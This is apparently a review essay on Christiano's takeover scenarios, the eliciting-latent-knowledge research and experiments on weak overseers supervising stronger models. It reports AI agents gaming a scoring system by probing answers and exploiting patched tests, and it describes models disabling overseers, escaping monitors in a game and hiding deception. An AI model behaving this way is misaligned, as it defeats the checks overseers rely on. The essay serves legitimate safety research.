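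The assumption is that such a copy always exists. An unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants while people are still working out what they want, so people need influence they can use for any purpose later. Christiano thought they could usually get it because the early steps are much the same whatever the goal. An AI that wants paperclips and a government that wants to keep its options open would both start by securing energy, computers and protection from attack.

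He had given a rough version of the same idea a year earlier. When 80,000 Hours asked what would happen if several countries or companies built powerful AI and only some of it was aligned, he guessed that if 10% of the AIs were aligned, people would get roughly 10% of the value they would get if all were aligned.

The argument can hold even if growth is fast. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them each period, while people, slowed by safety costs, multiply theirs by only 1.8. The AI would take about 44 periods to catch up (ln 99 / ln 1.11 ≈ 44), whether a period lasts a year or a week. But if the AI makes a leap that lets it use its resources 99 times as effectively, it catches up immediately, and people have no comparable technology with which to copy it. The argument therefore requires that progress at the frontier be smooth, or at least that aligned systems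 make the leaps. It also requires that power be spread widely enough that no unaligned system starts with most of it.

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important is that alignment may be hard, in which case the unaligned AI can use its full intelligence while people can't safely use the full intelligence of their own AI. Some of the others have little to do with technical skill. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat against software that is much less fragile than they are.

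### *What failure looks like*

Six months earlier, in March 2019, Christiano's *What failure looks like* described two ways things could go wrong if people failed to align AI during a gradual takeoff. It rejected the usual picture of a single malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first is a slow decline that results from training AI on what people can measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a company can find cleverer ways to manipulate its customers instead of serving them. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to achieve, so institutions pursue them more and more effectively over the years. A country that refuses to use these systems falls behind. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, and most of them may never agree that something has gone wrong.

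Christiano described a similar situation to Filan in 2021. In his example, a person who is very rich on paper keeps giving instructions, but nothing ever seems to come of them. The person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

The other failure ends suddenly. It extends Christiano's warning a year earlier about models that behave helpfully only to serve some other goal, which here is influence. Many such systems could be running factories, markets and armies when a war or cyberattack disrupts them. A few stop cooperating, which worsens the disruption, and then others stop too, until people can't recover control.

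In Christiano's story, each AI may be only slightly better than the last. The collapse comes from many systems failing together, so it doesn't require any one developer to be far ahead. He wrote that fast progress would make both problems worse and that fast takeoff could be an important risk factor, but that he would be afraid even with several years to prepare.

The essay also raises a problem with overseers that are nearly as smart as the model. Christiano pointed out that people would have to automate the systems that watch for influence-seeking, and that training could make those systems seek influence too. An overseer one gradient step behind its model is nearly as capable, which helps it follow what the model is doing. But it also has almost the same parameters, so it probably has almost the same faults.

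### Wentworth's objection: some faults stay hidden

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against the idea that time to experiment makes alignment much easier. He said the hard parts of the problem are those where nobody can easily see that something is wrong. He compared this to a portable air conditioner that cools the room it stands in while drawing hot air into the far corners of the house. Customers are satisfied because they don't think to check the far corners, so more years of reviews won't reveal the fault.

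Wentworth illustrated this with invented numbers. A group with a fixed set of skills can eventually find 80% of a system's problems, and will never find the other 20% because no one in it will think to ask the right questions. The group finds half of the discoverable problems in the first week, another quarter over the next two weeks, another eighth over the next four, and so on.

| Time spent | Share of all problems found |
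|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% |
| 3 weeks | 60% |
| 7 weeks | 70% |
| 15 weeks | 75% |
| 127 weeks (about two and a half years) | 79.4% |

Almost all the benefit comes within four months, and no amount of time raises the figure above 80%. If even one of the hidden problems is fatal, a slow takeoff ends as badly as a fast one.

Wentworth's opponent replied that extra time is worth having as long as there is some chance that none of the hidden problems is fatal. Wentworth thought it would take a miracle for none of them to be fatal. That depends on how many fatal problems there are to begin with. If each has an independent 20% chance of staying hidden, the group's chance of finding them all is 51% with three problems, 11% with ten, and about one in 800 with thirty. Wentworth's conclusion follows if alignment has dozens of separate ways to fail, but it is much less secure if there are only two or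 three.

Christiano had already given a reason to expect hidden faults to come to light. He told 80,000 Hours that most alignment problems would probably appear first as security problems, because attackers look for any difference between what an AI does and what its owner wants. If a shopping assistant slightly misjudges who deserves payment, thousands of people have a motive to find out how. Attackers have skills the developers lack, but they have no reason to look for faults they can't profit from, and those may include the most dangerous ones.

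Christiano gave a fuller answer in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour doubted that researchers could get useful feedback on alignment, and expected models to change qualitatively once they were used outside the laboratory. For instance, a model that could keep notes on the internet might store knowledge there that tools for inspecting its parameters would miss. Christiano thought researchers could deliberately produce the important failures in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. If a safety method relies on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can test whether they understand a weaker model. If it relies on the model being unable to distinguish a test from real use, they can measure whether it can.

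Researchers should then choose methods that have no particular reason to stop working just as models become dangerous. This reply depends on smooth training, because an experiment on a weak model is informative only if the stronger model works in much the same way. It also depends on developers acting on the results. Christiano guessed that if the dangers looked significant but subtle, concern about them would delay development by three to six months, and that in his median bad case the delay would be one to two years.

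Christiano described one experiment that he thought would persuade the large AI companies. Researchers would give a model a chance to cheat, along with an overseer that corrected it whenever it did. A weak model would behave well, and so would a stronger one until it could disable the overseer, which it would then do without any earlier failed attempts. The experiment would expose a hidden fault under controlled conditions. But he also listed ways the warning might not help. People might see the danger and be unable to fix it, or a model that was only pretending to be aligned might show no similar sign in the laboratory.

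Wentworth's numbers also rely on his assumption that the group's skills never change, but Christiano's near-equal overseer would change them, since every new model joins the search. Wentworth answered that this help would arrive too late. He thought alignment research was similar enough to other AI research that AI would become good at both at about the same time, and that by then AI would already be improving itself explosively. The other participant suggested that AI might do half of both kinds of work before that point, or that a leading developer might choose to use its AI for safety first. The pace of progress does matter here, because if AI takes a year or two to go from a useful research assistant to a full replacement for researchers, it can look for faults that people would have missed, but if the change takes a week, it probably can't.

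### The worst-case method from 2021

Christiano changed how he worked on the problem when he left OpenAI. *My research methodology* (March 2021), published a month before he announced ARC, describes a procedure that needs no advanced AI. He proposes a way of training an AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deliberately works against people. If he finds one, even an unlikely one, he changes the proposal or drops it. He wants a method for which he can think of no such story.

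ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu, turned this into a game between a "builder", who suggests methods, and a "breaker", who invents cases in which they fail. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI has predicted the theft, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone, but its owners see only a normal picture.

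The owners train part of the AI to answer questions, using cases they can check themselves. That part might learn to report what the AI knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both approaches would give the right answer in every case the owners can check, but after the theft only the first would reveal that the diamond was missing.

In one proposal, the builder suggests that AI could help people understand the vault better, so that they could label harder cases correctly. This is close to the idea behind amplification. The breaker answers that training may find better ways of modelling the world faster than people can learn them, even with AI assistance, so the model would again understand more than its overseers. In 2018 Christiano had called a huge gap between overseer and model unreasonable. Now he required any method to work despite such a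 gap, because he could tell a plausible story in which one appeared.

Christiano's discussion with Alfour shows that by the end of 2022 the overseer had become one part of the AI, which evaluates plans that another part proposes. According to Conjecture's summary, both parts belong to the same model and see the same data. If the model suddenly becomes much more capable, the evaluating part has access to the improvement too, much as both sides in a debate improve together. Christiano's research concerned the case where the planning part understands something that the evaluating part doesn't use in its answers. This design depends much less than ALBA did on the size of the step from one model to the next.

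The worst-case method therefore relies less on smooth training and doesn't count on early failures being visible. Its drawback is that researchers may reject methods that would have worked in practice, and the 2021 report contains no solution that the breaker couldn't defeat. Christiano also still hoped for gradual progress. His forecasts to Alfour included experiments on weaker models and a year or two of delay, which developers would need even more if the theoretical work hadn't succeeded by then.

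## Experiments since 2022 on weak overseers and stronger models

Christiano argued in 2018 that developers could always give a new model an overseer nearly as smart as the model itself. That year's experiments used a hand-written expert and pictures of digits, so they couldn't show whether such an overseer could supervise realistic work. Since 2022, researchers have had people or weaker models supervise stronger ones and measured the results. A smaller capability gap helps on some tasks, but on others the size of the gap matters less than whether the overseer can check the stronger model's claims.

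### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The design requires a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and researchers then mark the result. The participants are in a similar position to someone supervising superhuman AI, except that somebody else knows the answers.

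Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
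| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. They learned to trust the model on facts and distrust its arithmetic, but they also believed some false claims that it stated confidently. On exam questions where the four voters were as certain as the scale allowed, they were still wrong 19% of the time.

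The results leave out one unusually good participant from each group of five, because that person needed no help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Since Bowman and colleagues used only one model, they couldn't say how the benefit changes as the gap between overseer and model widens.

### How much of the gap a weak teacher recovers

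Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with small models, which let them vary the gap. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

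share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the effect of a wider gap between student and teacher depended on the task.

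| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% across some small gaps, near zero with the weakest teachers | Share falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

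On the language tests, a wider gap between teacher and student hurt results when the teacher had got worse, but not when the student had improved. So the size of the gap doesn't by itself predict how well oversight will work. The poor result on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer is the most worrying one for alignment, since reward models are trained to predict people's preferences.

Burns and colleagues also tested the idea of proceeding in small steps, which they credited to Christiano and others. In chess, they put two models between the weakest and the strongest, and each model taught the next. The final student recovered more of the gap than when the weakest model taught it directly, and the largest students benefited most. The procedure helped only slightly on language tests and not at all on chatbot replies. This makes sense, because small steps can help only where one large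 step loses more than several small ones do.

Another method worked best when the student was much stronger than the teacher. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. Their explanation was that a strong model already understands most of these tasks, so the teacher only has to bring out what it knows.

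That explanation also limits how far the result applies to superhuman models. GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing, including text on the kinds of question in the tests, while a superhuman model may know things that no one has written down. Such a model would probably also be very good at predicting human mistakes, so training it on human labels might teach it to repeat them, the problem raised in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both differences and thought they could make their results too optimistic.

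### Passing oversight up a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. They called the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat oversight the Houdini. If their ratings in a game are G and H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

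Each model also has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a particular game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and then level off once the model plays as well as possible. When models wrote programs for a simple counting game, the programs' skill followed this pattern.

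The main experiments used four games. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two models. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard then inspects the program. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays its monitor, and another model narrates.

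| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point general gap | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate has by far the best figure, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. All four figures are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their hidden faults worked. The Guards found the working faults of stronger models no harder to spot than those of weaker ones.

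These percentages already assume the best number of steps in a chain of oversight. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The calculation is simplest when skill on both sides rises one point for every point of general ability. Let D be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and A the Guard's head start, meaning how much higher a model rates as a Guard than as a Houdini. Then

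P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

For a total gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Size of each step | Head start of 800 | Head start of 400 | No head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 9% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 600 | 58% | 6% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 400 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 200 | 83% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 100 | 81% | 14% | 0.0005% |

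With a head start of 400, six steps are about 19 times as likely to succeed as one. Twelve steps are less likely to succeed than six, because the Guard wins each round more often but has to win twice as many rounds. If the Guard has no head start, extra steps only add chances to fail. As the head start becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about 174 points per step.

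The pattern changes when one side gains more from general ability. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the Guard gains more, so the best number of steps grows with the total gap. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gains more, and two steps are best only for medium-sized gaps. For larger gaps, a single step is best, though it is unlikely to succeed.

The head start has the same role here as the gain from bootstrapping in ALBA in 2016. Small steps let a developer use the head start repeatedly, but they don't create it. By this formula, the best steps are also fairly large, since a 174-point step would cover more than half the range of models that Engels and colleagues tested.

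But the formula probably overstates the risk of taking very small steps. With a head start of 400, the Guard has a 9% chance of losing even to a model no stronger than itself, and the formula applies this risk independently at every step. But two overseers separated by one adjustment in training would almost always catch or miss the same things. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that dependence between steps could make errors build up or partly cancel out.

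They also calculated how long people would keep control if they had to repeat the whole process at regular intervals. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing for good, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 6.6 attempts (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), which takes about 6.6 years at one attempt a year or 6.6 months at one a month. Faster progress would therefore be more dangerous if it made attempts more frequent, even if it made no single attempt harder.

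### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four models of different strength as judges of debates in which two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. The tasks covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images.

Debate helped most judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, a setup similar to the 2018 digit experiment. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. The weakest judge did better answering the questions itself than judging a debate. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse than it did answering alone. Debate seems to need a judge that is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them.

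Kenton and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one. Adding a second model to argue the other side helped judges catch wrong answers, though it also made them reject some right ones. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, which is mildly encouraging because more persuasive models might have been expected to mislead them more.

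A later experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and the same model, acting as a critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with letting the proposer argue unopposed. The gains below are in percentage points, on a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

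| Debaters | Judge | Debater's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

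The pairs in the top two rows worked on visual logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. The debater's lead over the judge is almost the same in the third and fourth rows, at 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly summarised what the critic said. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, too few to establish a general rule, and they presented theirs as a hypothesis.

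In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers compared human and AI judges of debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technical subjects, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single consultant didn't help. When AI judges started from their own beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

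Human judges gained the most from debate, even though they were probably further behind the debaters than any of these models. They also had much more room to improve, so their larger gains aren't evidence that a wide gap helps. Still, the result shows that non-experts can learn something from a debate between far more knowledgeable models. However, when groups of similar judges discussed their verdicts, members who started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those who started in a mistaken minority.

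Those experiments tested finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested debate as the source of reward during training. Researchers at Google DeepMind used a small, fixed judge to stand in for a previous generation of AI. The model in training started slightly below the judge at mathematics but soon overtook it. When the judge scored the model's solutions without a debate, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

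Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so the critic made up about 45% of the difference. The critic helped only when its objections had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. This happened even when the gap between judge and model was small.

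### Whether each model can help to align the next

Developers already use models to train other models, so researchers now disagree mainly about how far they can trust the process as it repeats. Supporters can cite *Trust Functions* (2026), in which the benefits accumulated along a chain of models. A model with 0.6 billion parameters taught a larger one, which taught the next, up to 14 billion parameters. A filter screened each teacher's labels by estimating which ones were trustworthy. On strategy games, the final model scored 48.2, compared with 39.1 for a chain without the filter, and it beat a model of the same size trained on correct answers.

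A weak overseer may not need to supply labels. In an experiment described in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model only criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model improved by learning from the criticism. Finding a flaw in an answer can be easier than producing a better answer or deciding whether the whole answer is right.

Sceptics worry about mistakes that overseers miss. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that an imperfectly aligned overseer might have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model might exploit it. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds that a strong model may inherit such errors, make them worse or act on them confidently. Average accuracy can hide this problem, because a model may improve on most questions while becoming more confidently wrong about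 a few.

The evidence on inherited errors is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, but that larger students copied fewer. This favors wide gaps between teacher and student, but implies that a student only slightly stronger than its teacher will copy more. A chain of small steps may still remove more errors overall than one large step. If each student keeps 95% of its teacher's errors, 54% of the original errors remain after twelve steps, compared with 70% after a single large step that keeps 70%. This assumes that students drop errors at random and add none of their own. An error that no model in the chain can detect will survive any number of steps.

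More training doesn't necessarily help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies in which adding examples labelled by the weaker teacher eventually removed the stronger student's advantage over it. With enough of these examples, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

Christiano thought faults might shrink from one generation of models to the next, and one simulation suggests what that would require. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats models as a population that passes on training data, design features and training goals, and whose members survive based on their results in safety tests. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well. The only strategy that improved all three of the paper's measures combined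 increasingly capable evaluators with tests that changed over time. The result depends on the inheritance rules the researchers chose.

Experiments with real models provide much less evidence about deception, because most of those models weren't trying to deceive their overseers. The students in weak-to-strong training had no known reason to hide their abilities. A student with such a reason could answer correctly throughout the test, recover the whole performance gap and behave differently later. Engels and colleagues did instruct models to deceive, but a model following such an instruction may be much worse at deception than one pursuing its own goal. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers had trained the models used as debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for false answers. The DeepMind researchers gave some models misaligned instructions and found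 that training still made them more accurate. That is encouraging, but an explicit instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model conceals.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* provided some of the best evidence about unwanted behaviour, though the experiment wasn't designed to study it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to invent better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a set of chatbot replies. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another successful method failed on programming.

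The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to discover the correct answers. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need a weak teacher. After the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

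When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it gave no clear improvement. They suspected that they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough. They now expect the main difficulty in this kind of research to be designing tests that agents can't exploit, and they recommend testing every discovery on data the agents have never seen. Such tests need questions with known answers, so to check whether a successor has a hidden goal, researchers would first need examples in which they already knew the model's goal.
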